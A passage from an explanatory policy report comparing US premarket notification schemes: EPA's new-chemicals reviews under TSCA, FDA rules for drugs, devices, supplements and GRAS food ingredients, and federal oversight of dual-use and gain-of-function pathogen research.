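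The law firm Bergeson & Campbell, which represents chemical companies, counts cases differently and found that they fell from 165 in fiscal 2024 to 135 in fiscal 2025. The firm found it promising that the 18 notices EPA both received and decided in fiscal 2025 took less than six months on average. But only notices that move quickly can be received and decided in the same year, so this average is a poor guide to how long other notices take.

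EPA attributes much of the problem to the 2016 amendments. It had previously made determinations on only a fifth of submissions, so it estimates that the duty to decide on all of them increased its workload about fivefold. This probably overstates the change, because staff had already done some work on the notices they dropped. Still, a written finding that a chemical is unlikely to be dangerous requires much more analysis than deciding to take no action.

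Late information adds to EPA's work. From October 2024 to March 2025, 80 of the 258 risk assessments that EPA completed were revisions or additions to earlier ones, often because a company had sent new data. But representatives of one manufacturer told GAO that they did not know what to submit because EPA's guidance dated from June 1997, Manufacturing Dive reported.

EPA has also lost staff. Freedhoff told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that the part of the agency that administers TSCA had roughly 360 people at the end of the Biden administration and about 40 fewer by March 2026. EPA as a whole had lost about a quarter of its staff in a year, and a third of the lawyers who supported its work on chemical safety had gone. She said the programme had never had enough resources to meet its deadlines. Company fees pay for about a quarter of new chemical reviews, according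 to Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, the committee's senior Democrat.

### Industry's case

Chemical companies object to the restrictions as well as the wait. Richard Engler, a chemist at Bergeson & Campbell who spent 17 years at EPA, testified at the same hearing for a coalition of companies. He said that EPA imposes some restriction on 85 to 90% of new chemicals and that missing data are not the main cause of delay. In his view, EPA treats almost any hazard as a possible unreasonable risk, even when exposure is extremely unlikely or the hazard is an ordinary one such as skin irritation. He said EPA had restricted biodegradable ingredients safe enough for its own list of safer cleaning products.

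As a result, he said, many of the coalition's members had given up on the American market for some chemicals and registered them in Europe, Canada or Asia instead. Senator Kevin Cramer, who chaired the hearing, mentioned a company that labels its newest products "non-TSCA" because it plans to sell them everywhere except the United States. He also said that European and Asian authorities approve specialised chemicals for making semiconductors in under three months.

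These are mostly examples chosen by people who want the law changed, and nobody has a reliable count of the chemicals that companies never submitted. The fall in notices since 2017 is consistent with Engler's account, but it could also reflect higher fees or a weaker market. Freedhoff replied that EPA gave priority to semiconductor chemicals under Biden and reviewed them in about a third of the time it took for others. Some types of chemicals still get through review in under 90 days.

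A strict rule for new chemicals can increase risk where the old ones are worse, and this is industry's best argument. Most chemicals on the inventory have never had a TSCA review, as Freedhoff agreed. If EPA delays a safer substitute for two years, manufacturers keep using the older product, and any harm it does will not appear in the statistics on new chemicals. Senator John Curtis said the rules had kept an environmentally worse chemical in aircraft cargo holds, although the passenger cabins of the same planes could use a safer one.

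EPA's record does not fully support Engler's claim that it had been this strict under four administrations. In fiscal 2019, during President Trump's first term, EPA listed 267 of 402 completed cases as allowed without restrictions. In fiscal 2023 it listed only 20 of 145. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions. EPA counts a chemical as unrestricted even if the agency also adopts a rule limiting other uses, which Engler would count as a restriction. Even so, results under the same statute differed greatly between the two years.

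Outright refusals are rare in every year. From June 2016 to April 2025, EPA completed 2,267 cases. It allowed 777 chemicals without restrictions and 1,001 with them, and companies withdrew 466 notices. It forbade sale in only 23 cases, either altogether or until the company had done more tests. A federal appeals court struck down nine of the ten from fiscal 2024. EPA's power lies mainly in setting conditions, and companies that will not accept them, or cannot wait, can withdraw.

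### The health groups' case

Health and environmental groups worry that EPA approves chemicals too easily. A duty to decide changes the pressure on staff, because a company that cannot start without a finding has a strong reason to press for a quick and favourable one. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), which represents EPA whistleblowers, alleges that managers altered risk assessments to get chemicals onto the market, according to Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process*. After several complaints to its hotline, the EPA Office of Inspector General audited the programme's record-keeping, quality checks and staff performance standards. The American Chemistry Council responded to PEER by pointing to delays in the reviews, though a slow review can still be biased.

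The 267 unrestricted approvals in fiscal 2019 fit both the groups' account and the claim that EPA had become more realistic about exposure that year, so the totals do not show which explanation is right. An independent reassessment of a sample of those chemicals would be much better evidence.

Critics are also concerned about who now runs the office. Senator Jeff Merkley told the hearing that a person who had led industry's campaign against limits on formaldehyde was approving new chemicals, and that a former leader of the American Chemistry Council was in charge of existing ones. But the findings published so far do not show a return to the approvals of 2019. Beveridge & Diamond counted only 13 findings in the first half of 2026 that a chemical or microorganism was not likely to present an unreasonable risk. In every other review it completed, EPA found that there might be such a risk and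 had to issue an order. These counts do not measure how strict the orders are, and an agency under pressure could weaken the conditions while issuing just as many.

The groups have firmer evidence about exemptions. A company that makes no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply for a low-volume exemption, which has a 30-day review instead of the usual 90. Applications for this and other exemptions make up over half of the new-chemical submissions EPA receives each year. Merkley said that EPA had allowed 600 PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals, under low-volume exemptions. Until 2025, EPA's regulations also let companies start making a chemical under the main exemptions when the review period ended, even if EPA had not decided. The 2016 amendments had therefore left a large part of the programme under the old rule that companies could proceed if EPA did not respond.

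### The 2024 rule and the fight over the statute

EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) closed that gap when it took effect in January 2025. Companies now need EPA's approval before they start production under the exemption for low-volume chemicals or the one for chemicals with low release and exposure. The rule makes PFAS and certain other persistent, toxic chemicals that build up in living things ineligible for both exemptions. It also removed wording that still allowed production to begin when the time for a full review ran out, a right Congress had abolished more than eight years earlier.

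The rule sets out in more detail what a complete notice must contain, to reduce repeated work. EPA expected this to save the agency about $1.1 million a year, while industry would spend 4,528 fewer hours but about $203,000 more in total. Some businesses and other commenters argued that the 2016 amendments made only minor changes to the programme. EPA disagreed because the old law had not required it to review and decide on every notice. The rule faces a challenge in the federal appeals court for the western states, which scheduled argument for August 2026.

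Republicans in both houses of Congress want to go further and change the statute. House Republicans circulated a broad draft in January 2026, and Senator Shelley Moore Capito released a narrower one on new chemicals in February. The Senate draft would speed up reviews of familiar chemicals, let accredited outside assessors help with reviews, and create a "stewardship" pathway for chemicals with narrowly defined uses, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*. Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026) reports that it would also extend EPA's power to charge fees by 20 years. Environmental groups called the draft "worse than we could have imagined", according to Borst's *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill* (2026). In August, more than 30 scientists and health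 advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

One provision of the draft could bring back the old problem by replacing the test that a chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk with a test that it is "more likely than not" to do so. Senator Alex Padilla objected that EPA could not then restrict a chemical with a 45% chance of causing cancer in pregnant women. Whitehouse raised the concern that EPA would have to make this judgment before it had gathered the data for it. Freedhoff thought this was possible and wanted Congress to ask EPA's scientists how they would apply the test.

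Engler had suggested the new wording. He said EPA now demands something like 99% confidence before it lets a chemical through without restrictions, and that staff need guidance on how much uncertainty to accept. That is a reasonable request, but Congress could give that guidance without making EPA prove a probable risk for a chemical that nobody has tested.

The two sides also disagree about what would happen under the draft when EPA misses a deadline. Padilla believed that in several circumstances the draft would let chemicals through because an understaffed agency was late, and Freedhoff said that any such provision would be a return to the 1976 law. Bergeson & Campbell found that only the stewardship pathway would let a chemical onto the market this way. Whitehouse wanted to be sure that a company could never win approval by withholding information until the deadline passed. Under the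 present law, a company gains little by doing this, because its chemical stays off the market while it delays.

None of these changes has passed. Neither draft had been formally introduced by the end of June, and Congress put off the amendments as the midterm elections approached, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026). EPA's power to collect fees was due to expire on 30 September, and Congress extended it only to 11 December 2026. *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Aidala, 2026), written after the Democrats had won both houses, predicted that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fee authority but would probably leave the rest of the law alone.

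## Why did notices harden for drugs and devices but not for food ingredients?

Merger and chemical notices went to different agencies, with different staffs, budgets and allies in Congress, and any of these differences might explain why the two schemes worked so differently. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a better comparison, because it has handled drugs, medical devices, dietary supplements and food ingredients under separate rules.

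| Product | Original rule | Rule in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 1938: the company could sell after 60 days unless FDA objected | No sale until FDA approves the drug as safe and effective |
| Devices similar to older ones | 1976: the company could sell after 90 days unless FDA objected | No sale until FDA finds the device "substantially equivalent" to an older one |
| New ingredients in dietary supplements | 1994: the company may sell 75 days after notifying FDA | Unchanged |
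| Food substances "generally recognized as safe" | 1958: no notice required | Unchanged, though FDA has proposed to require a notice |

### Sixty days to object

In 1937 the Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug against bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison similar to antifreeze, and 107 people died, as Bren (2001) recounts in FDA's consumer magazine. Companies did not then have to show that a drug was safe before selling it. The government could fine Massengill only for misbranding, because the company called the product an "elixir", which should contain alcohol, and it had none.

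FDA officials argued that the deaths showed the need for a "governmental licensing system", according to Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 created a weaker system. A company had to submit evidence that its new drug was safe and then wait 60 days, which FDA could extend to 180. If FDA did nothing, the application took effect, but FDA could refuse it after a hearing if the company had not shown that the drug was safe. The company therefore bore the burden of proof, which the chemicals law of 1976 placed on EPA.

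Frances Kelsey, who joined FDA as a medical reviewer in August 1960, described the system in a memoir the agency published. Her colleagues feared that somebody would be "asleep at the switch" and let a drug through by accident, which she understood had happened once. So on the fifty-ninth day after each application arrived, staff got a reminder to check that a letter had gone out if there was any cause for concern.

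The letter usually told the company that its application was incomplete. The application then counted as withdrawn under the law, and a new 60-day period began when the company resubmitted it with more data. Reviewers could repeat this whenever they found deficiencies, which let them stop the clock by demanding information. They had to list the deficiencies, and Kelsey thought it "not sporting" to put a file aside and send the letter at the last moment. But a gap in the chemistry, the animal studies or the human trials was enough to hold up the drug.

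### Thalidomide

In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Kelsey's supervisors gave her the file because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. She found many of the clinical reports closer to testimonials than to studies. The pharmacologist asked whether the drug looked harmless in animals only because they absorbed so little of it, and the chemist found problems too. On 10 November, as the time for review ran out, Kelsey told the company that its application was incomplete, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe*.

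Merrell wanted to start selling before Christmas, the best season for sedatives. Its representative repeatedly phoned and visited Kelsey and complained to her superiors, but she kept asking for data. Early in 1961 she read a British doctor's letter about nerve damage in long-term users and asked the company about that too. In November a German paediatrician identified thalidomide as the cause of severe birth defects, which affected an estimated 10,000 or more children in 46 countries. When Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962, FDA had kept the drug off the market for 18 months under a law that gave it 60 days.

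Kelsey deserves much of the credit, but Warsh (2018) notes that she belonged to a team applying new professional standards. Accounts that present her as a lone hero often omit this. FDA's reviewers had already turned the notice into something close to an approval process, although it still depended on someone writing a letter in time.

The scheme also had a large gap, because the waiting period applied only to sales. *Orphans in the Market* explains that before 1962 a company could distribute a drug freely to qualified investigators if it labelled the drug as experimental. Merrell gave more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,000 American doctors, who passed them on to nearly 20,000 patients, several hundred of them pregnant. Seventeen children in the United States were born with deformities associated with the drug. Kelsey had asked Merrell for a list of investigators and received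 30 or 40 names. FDA discovered the rest only after the company withdrew the drug.

### Approval from 1962

The *Drug Amendments of 1962* reversed the silence rule, so a drug now stayed off the market if FDA missed its deadline. Companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also closed much of the gap in experimental use by strengthening FDA's control over trials and requiring patients' informed consent.

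The 1962 amendments also applied to older drugs. Companies had submitted 13,000 applications by 1962, according to FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*, and many had taken effect without proof that the drug worked. In a 1973 Supreme Court case, Justice Douglas described a line of citrus-extract capsules, sold for conditions ranging from bleeding to high blood pressure, whose applications had taken effect in the 1950s. After 1962, FDA examined the capsules for effectiveness along with the other older drugs. Congress can therefore undo tacit approvals, but FDA had to review years of old files to do it.

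Requiring approval also has drawbacks. From the 1960s, critics complained of a "drug lag", meaning that new medicines reached European patients before American ones. In Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a former FDA employee agrees, with qualifications, that long reviews have delayed treatments, but says that the lag has since disappeared and that FDA has recently been the world's fastest drug reviewer. Much of the improvement came from fees that companies have paid since 1992, which let FDA hire more staff. The fees also raised suspicions that FDA depended on the industry it reviewed.

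### Clearance by comparison

Medical devices followed a similar path, but FDA ended up deciding a narrower question, whether a new device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market before the law. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sorted devices by risk and required full approval, with evidence of safety and effectiveness, for the riskiest new ones. Congress did not want to take existing devices off the market, or to protect their makers from competitors by holding only newcomers to the stricter standard. Section 510(k) therefore required a company to notify FDA at least 90 days before selling a device. A substantially equivalent device could follow the rules for the older device and usually avoid full approval.

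At first the company could start selling the device after 90 days if FDA had not objected. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 made the company wait for an FDA order finding the device equivalent to an older one, called the predicate. To get the order, the company must show that the device has the same intended use as the predicate. It must also show either that the device has the same technological characteristics or, with data, that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety.

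The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with something older. A pump cleared this year might resemble one from 2015, which resembled one from 1998, which resembled one sold in 1975. FDA could have checked every comparison even if no one had tested the first pump in a proper trial.

The Supreme Court considered the 510(k) process in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a case about a pacemaker wire that failed. The Court noted that full approval took FDA 1,200 hours on average, while a 510(k) review took 20. Because the review was mainly about equivalence rather than safety, the Court let the patient sue the manufacturer under state law. In 2011 an Institute of Medicine committee, which FDA had asked to study the process, concluded that comparing a new device with an untested one cannot establish that the new one is safe. The committee recommended replacing the process, but FDA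 kept it.

The committee lacked the data to say whether cleared devices were generally dangerous. Defenders of 510(k) point out that most cleared devices are modest variations on familiar ones, and that doctors would learn little from an expensive full trial of every new infusion pump. This argument is much less convincing for implants, because a small change in shape or material can matter and removal requires surgery. About 93,000 people had received the metal-on-metal hips that the manufacturer DePuy recalled in 2010, and FDA had cleared the American version without a clinical trial.

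The 1990 law changed what happened when FDA did not respond to a notice, but FDA still compared devices with their predecessors. A company now needs FDA's permission, but FDA can give it without establishing that the device is safe in its own right.

### Seventy-five days for supplements

Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, a company must notify FDA 75 days before selling an ingredient that was not sold in American supplements before 15 October 1994. The company must explain why it expects the ingredient to be safe. FDA can write back that the evidence is inadequate, but its letter does not ban the product. To stop the sale of an unsafe supplement, the government has to prove its case in court.

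By 2016 FDA had received fewer than 1,000 of these notices, although it estimated that more than 5,000 new supplements came on the market each year. Most new products combine old ingredients and need no notice, so the gap between these figures overstates the number of missing notices. But FDA often cannot tell whether a company should have filed, because there is no authoritative list of the ingredients sold before the cut-off date.

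The law also exempts ingredients already present in the food supply, if nobody has chemically altered them. A company can first add a new ingredient to an ordinary food, which it may not have to notify anyone about, and then use this exemption.

### Ingredients that companies judge for themselves

The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 requires FDA approval for a new additive but exempts any substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS) for its intended use. The exemption covers vinegar and salt, but companies can also apply it to substances that few people have ever eaten. The company decides whether its ingredient qualifies, and it need not tell FDA.

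In law, an ingredient that is generally recognized as safe must meet the same standard as an approved additive, a reasonable certainty of no harm, and the supporting data must be public. FDA used to affirm this status itself for some ingredients, but its *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (1997) proposed replacing that process with a voluntary notice. The agency began accepting notices the next year and made the programme permanent in 2016.

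The best figures come from FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the economic analysis of a rule the agency proposed in August 2026. From February 1998 to March 2025, FDA filed 1,234 notices about human food. It answered that it had no questions about 924 of them and found the company's basis insufficient in only 17. Companies asked FDA to stop evaluating another 203, and 90 were still pending. A company that expects a bad answer can avoid it by withdrawing its notice, and no rule then stops it from selling the ingredient based on its own conclusion that the ingredient is safe.

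Nobody knows how many ingredients companies have never mentioned to FDA. A 2011 study, based partly on interviews with the food industry, estimated that there were 1,000 in human food. FDA treats that as a minimum and assumes between 1,000 and 3,000 for human and animal food together. These figures exclude another 1,740 flavourings that FDA's regulations neither authorise nor prohibit, but that an expert panel of the flavour industry's association has judged. Perrone (2026) reported that campaigners blame the policy for thousands of unvetted ingredients. That number is plausible if it includes flavourings, though the industry's panel has reviewed those.

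### The 2026 proposal

In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told FDA to explore ending companies' freedom to decide for themselves whether an ingredient is generally recognized as safe (GRAS), according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026). The proposed rule would do much less. It would require a notice, with seven exceptions, but companies could sell an ingredient before filing and during FDA's review. At a webinar in October, FDA officials stressed that qualifying substances would remain exempt from premarket approval, according to Sherman's *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (2026).

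FDA would have 45 days to decide whether to file a notice. It would check only whether the notice was complete, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification Requirement* (2026). The time allowed for evaluating the science would increase from 180 days to as much as 360, according to Kelley Drye's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026). For ingredients already on the market, companies would have a year to send basic information without a full safety analysis. If they reported all of the roughly 2,000 such substances FDA assumes exist, the agency would receive more submissions in that year than the number of notices it had filed in the previous 27 years.

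Under the rule, a company that failed to file a notice could still legally sell the ingredient (AGG, *Self-GRAS No More*, 2026). FDA would merely consider the missing notice when choosing which substances to examine. The rule would not cover ingredients used in supplements, because this type of notice is not available for them (Haynes Boone, *Your Review and Input Is Needed*). But it would reveal some of the ingredients that companies put into food before supplements to avoid the 75-day notice.

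FDA expects the rule to cost between $10 million and $12 million a year and could not put a value on the benefits. The rule would still be an improvement, because FDA now sometimes learns of an unsafe ingredient only after people fall ill. Public comments close on 9 December 2026.

### Why the rules diverged

Disasters are the most common explanation, and they clearly account for part of the difference. Drug law changed after the elixir deaths and again after thalidomide, while food ingredients have caused few sudden, visible catastrophes. Their harms are more often slow and hard to trace to one substance. But thalidomide fits this explanation less well, because the 1938 law had largely worked. The danger was also the drug's safety, whereas the main new test in 1962 was effectiveness.

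Food and supplements have had disasters as well. Doctors linked ephedra, a stimulant in weight-loss supplements, to heart attacks and deaths, including that of a professional baseball player in 2003. FDA banned ephedra supplements the next year, and in 2006 Congress required companies to report serious harms after they occurred but did not change the 75-day notice. Ephedra was on sale before 1994, so a stricter notice would not have kept it off the market. That reason does not apply to tara flour. Nearly 400 people reported falling ill in 2022 after eating a lentil dish that contained it, and FDA concluded two years later that the flour did not qualify as GRAS, but Congress did not change the law.

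The political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2007), in *Reputation and Power*, attributes FDA's strength to its reputation. Officials, doctors, companies and politicians came to see the agency as expert and protective, which helped it win and use the power to keep drugs off the market. As Asterisk's reviewer summarises his account, FDA and its allies in Congress shaped how the public understood each disaster. Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill was failing in 1962 when his subcommittee leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*. The article appeared in July, President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and the bill became law in October.

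Carpenter's argument about reputation explains the timing better than the disaster alone does, because a bill and an admired agency were ready when the public became alarmed. It explains less about food, where the same agency remained weak. Carpenter could reply that an agency can have different reputations in different fields, and that FDA's standing among scientists and doctors came mainly from its work on drugs. But he also says that power supports reputation, so some of FDA's prestige in drugs may have come from its authority to refuse them. FDA kept that authority even as its prestige declined. The share of Americans who thought it did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006.

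*Drug Kingpin*, a hostile review of Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that concern for reputation also leads regulators to delay new products they are uneasy about, because blocking something harmful wins them esteem. That incentive may well make officials too cautious, but food officials presumably want esteem too, and they have no approval to withhold.

Organised opposition explains the supplement law better than disasters or reputation. Before 1994 manufacturers and health-food shops told customers that FDA would take away their vitamins, and persuaded large numbers of them to write to Congress. Drug companies also fought Kefauver, and Congress removed most of his provisions on prices. But they had no similar mass of customers to oppose the requirement to prove that medicines worked, and thalidomide had made their position harder to defend. Patients became a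 powerful lobby only in the 1980s, when people with AIDS and cancer demanded faster access to experimental drugs. FDA responded with quicker routes to approval but still required proof that drugs worked.

These explanations concern why Congress wrote such different laws. The text of those laws then largely determined what FDA's staff could do with a notice. Kelsey could keep asking for data because the 1938 Act required the company to prove safety and let FDA refuse an application that failed to do so. A reviewer who doubts the safety of a food ingredient today can say that the notice is inadequate, but the company did not need to file it and does not need a favourable answer.

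FDA is now trying to require a notice under the same food statute, although it admitted in 2016 that it lacked "express statutory authority" to do so. Its proposal relies instead on more general provisions about food additives and rulemaking. AGG expects a court challenge, and the limited consequences for companies that do not file may reflect FDA's doubts about how much the statute allows. Congress could settle the matter, but it has not enacted any of the bills on the subject, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations* (2026).

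## What came of the duty to report dual-use research?

FDA had to search an old food statute for the authority to require a notice, but the federal agencies that fund biology could simply attach a reporting duty to their grants. Since 2012 they have done this to learn about "dual-use" research, meaning legitimate work whose results someone could also use to cause harm.

A great deal of biology is dual-use in this sense, so the duty covered a narrower category, "dual use research of concern". ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a guide from the health department's preparedness office, defines this as life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that people could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Much of the debate concerns "gain-of-function"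 experiments, which give an organism a new or stronger ability. Many of these are harmless, but some make a pathogen deadlier or easier to spread.

### Reports to the funder

The controversy began in 2011 with two projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The researchers had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it was thought to kill about 60% of those who caught it.

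The government responded with two policies. The first, in March 2012, told funding agencies to look for worrying research among the projects they paid for. The second, in September 2014, told research institutions to look for it themselves. Both covered 15 agents and toxins, including Ebola and bird flu, and seven experimental effects, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Under the two policies, a report went through these steps:

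1. Scientists working with a listed agent had to alert their institution to any potential dual-use concern, as The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* describes.
2. A committee at the institution decided whether the work met the definition. The institution then had 30 days to tell the funding agency.
3. If the work did meet the definition, the institution had 90 days to send the agency a draft plan for reducing the risks, and the agency had 60 days to settle it.
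4. The plan could change the experiment, tighten security or limit how the scientists communicated their results. If such measures were not enough, the government could classify the research or stop paying for it, according to FAS (2012), the Federation of American Scientists.
5. Twice a year, the agency sent the president's homeland security adviser a count of its projects and a summary of the risks and precautions.

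The reporting duty was already much more than a bare notice, because it came with deadlines, a standard and a range of possible measures. But it relied heavily on scientists and their own universities to make the first judgment, and both stood to lose time or money if they found a problem. ASPR defends this on the grounds that institutions know their own research best, which is probably true but does not remove the conflict of interest.

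The government could also enforce the duty only through grant money. A university that took federal life-science funding had to follow the 2014 policy, but a company that took none did not have to report its research to the government. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

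One older programme does cover private laboratories. Under laws passed in 2002, anyone who holds certain dangerous "select agents" must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, whoever funds the work. Some experiments with these agents need the programme's approval before they start, and violators face civil penalties. These laws created something like a licence to possess the most dangerous known pathogens, but the duty to report dual-use research remained a condition of funding.

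### A review before the money

In October 2014 the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, recommended extra oversight for the small subset of gain-of-function research that could produce a pathogen with pandemic potential.

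The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted such a review in December 2017. It applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning pathogens that had been made more transmissible or virulent and were likely to spread widely and cause serious illness. If NIH wanted to fund such a proposal, a committee at its infectious disease institute decided whether HHS had to review it. If so, the researchers could accept the review, remove or change the risky part, or submit a new proposal. If they accepted, an HHS group applied eight criteria, including whether the likely benefits justified the risks, before NIH decided on funding.

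This reversed the usual order of a notification duty, because the scientists had to wait for a decision before they got the money. Klotz and Koblentz wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the principles were reasonable but the review process was too weak. No other federal department published its own process.

### What the reports produced

The review handled few cases. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), NIH had referred four projects to HHS by July 2025. Researchers changed three of the projects or removed elements from them to make them acceptable, and HHS did not fund the fourth. Over roughly the same period, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved the 15 listed agents and toxins.

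Most work on a listed pathogen does not try to enhance it, and some researchers may have dropped a risky experiment rather than face a review, so these figures do not show that NIH missed hundreds of dangerous projects. But the definition was a serious weakness. In 2023 the biosecurity advisory board concluded that it was too narrow because a pathogen had to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent to qualify. The same year, GAO recommended that HHS develop standard terms so that its agencies would identify such proposals consistently. HHS had not developed them by December 2025.

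It is also hard to tell what the wider duty to report achieved, because the agencies sent their counts and summaries to the White House but did not publish them. FDA officials told GAO that they did not share this information because nothing required them to. They also said their agency had never refused funding or approval for a pathogen project because of its risks. Officials at two other agencies favoured publishing totals, including the number of projects turned down over risk. GAO recommended publishing the outcomes of reviews and the precautions taken, with allowance for security. It had examined the agencies' procedures but had not checked whether the agencies followed them.

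The best evidence from inside institutions comes from a survey in March and April 2024. Researchers sent it to 1,096 people, mainly biosafety staff, and analysed 520 responses from the United States, nearly half of them from people at universities. Of the 520 respondents, 126 said their workplace did research subject to the dual-use policy, 231 said it did not, 50 did not know, and many skipped the question.

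On a scale from 1 to 5, the respondents rated the policies they administered below the midpoint for reducing risk, giving the dual-use policy an average of 2.8 and the 2017 policy 2.65. University staff rated the money available for this oversight at 2.1 and 1.8 respectively, compared with 2.9 for the select agent programme, which has the force of law. These are opinions from people who chose to respond, so they are better evidence of how the system worked day to day than of how much risk it prevented.

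At institutions with five or more biosafety staff, 56% of respondents reported research subject to the dual-use policy, compared with 14% at institutions with only one. Institutions that do risky work probably hire more biosafety staff, but larger teams may also recognise more of it. A further 63 respondents said their workplace did research that might produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen. That is many more than the four referrals, but several respondents may have worked at the same place, and they may have applied the definition more broadly than NIH did.

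### The EcoHealth condition

In 2014 NIH gave a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. Part of the work took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Researchers there gave a bat virus called WIV1 spike proteins from eight other coronaviruses. A virus uses these proteins to attach to cells. The modified viruses could infect human cells.

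Critics argued that the 2014 pause should have covered this research and that HHS should later have reviewed it. Others pointed out that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the changes had not made it more transmissible. NIH sided with the second group but added a safeguard to the grant in 2016. If a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, EcoHealth had to stop the experiments with it and notify NIH immediately.

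Whether EcoHealth broke this condition depends partly on how one measures growth. In one experiment, mice infected with one of the modified viruses became sicker than mice infected with WIV1. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that the grant required EcoHealth to report this result right away and that EcoHealth had failed to do so. EcoHealth replied that it had described the experiment in its April 2018 annual report and that NIH had raised no concern. It also argued that the researchers had measured copies of the viruses' genetic material rather than live virus, and that the early difference between the viruses had disappeared by the end of the experiment.

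EcoHealth's next annual report was due in September 2019 but did not reach NIH until August 2021. EcoHealth said that NIH's online system had locked it out, which NIH disputed. The health department's inspector general reported in January 2023 that NIH had given EcoHealth little guidance on how to comply with the growth condition. NIH waited nearly two years to ask about the late report, and it concluded that a virus had passed the limit only after reading it.

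EcoHealth has a point about measurement, because a numerical limit means little if the funder does not say what to count. But the condition existed so that NIH could judge surprising results, so a grantee in doubt should have called NIH. NIH also could suspend the grant and had a limit that should have prompted it to act, but it had not made sure that anyone was watching for the notice. HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024 and barred it for five years in January 2025, about seven years after the experiment. The case attracted attention because of the suspicion that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, but *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (Science, 2024) notes that the bat viruses in this research were only distantly related to the one that caused the pandemic.

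### One policy, and then a pause

In May 2024 the White House merged the dual-use and pandemic pathogen policies into one, to take effect a year later. The new policy replaced the list of 15 agents with a broader one that included every select agent, and widened the definition of a pandemic pathogen to include those likely to cause moderate disease. Ordinary dual-use research ("Category 1") still went to the institution and the funder, while research that could create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen ("Category 2") also needed approval from the department. NIH planned to require reports every year for Category 1 and every six months for Category 2, according to COGR, an association of research universities.

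Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but he regretted that the government would not give the public details of the risky projects.

On 5 May 2025, as the policy was about to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to replace it and to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order defined this as research that could have significant consequences for society and that sought or achieved any of seven outcomes. These outcomes were almost the same as the seven effects that had triggered a report since 2012.

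On 18 June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would end funding for such projects in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and would suspend the rest. NIH would not consider exceptions. Institutions had 12 days to search their NIH-supported research for other projects that met the definition, and had to immediately report any they found. They knew in advance that NIH would stop funding any project they reported.

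### The July 2026 policy

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out in July 2026, more than a year after the order. It drops the list of agents, covers almost anything biological that can cause disease or other harm, and sorts research into four groups.

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function: seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes, and could seriously harm society | Prohibited |
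| Potential dangerous gain-of-function: could potentially lead to one of those outcomes and to serious harm | Allowed only after an independent board has reviewed it |
| Research in a country of concern, or abroad by a person or institution of concern | Prohibited |
| Other research abroad that could pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the risk and of the institution's oversight |

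The seven outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to vaccines or drugs, and the revival of an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers creating "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. Purely computational research, including the design of new organisms, remains eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. But the policy applies if a scientist proposes to make one of those organisms.

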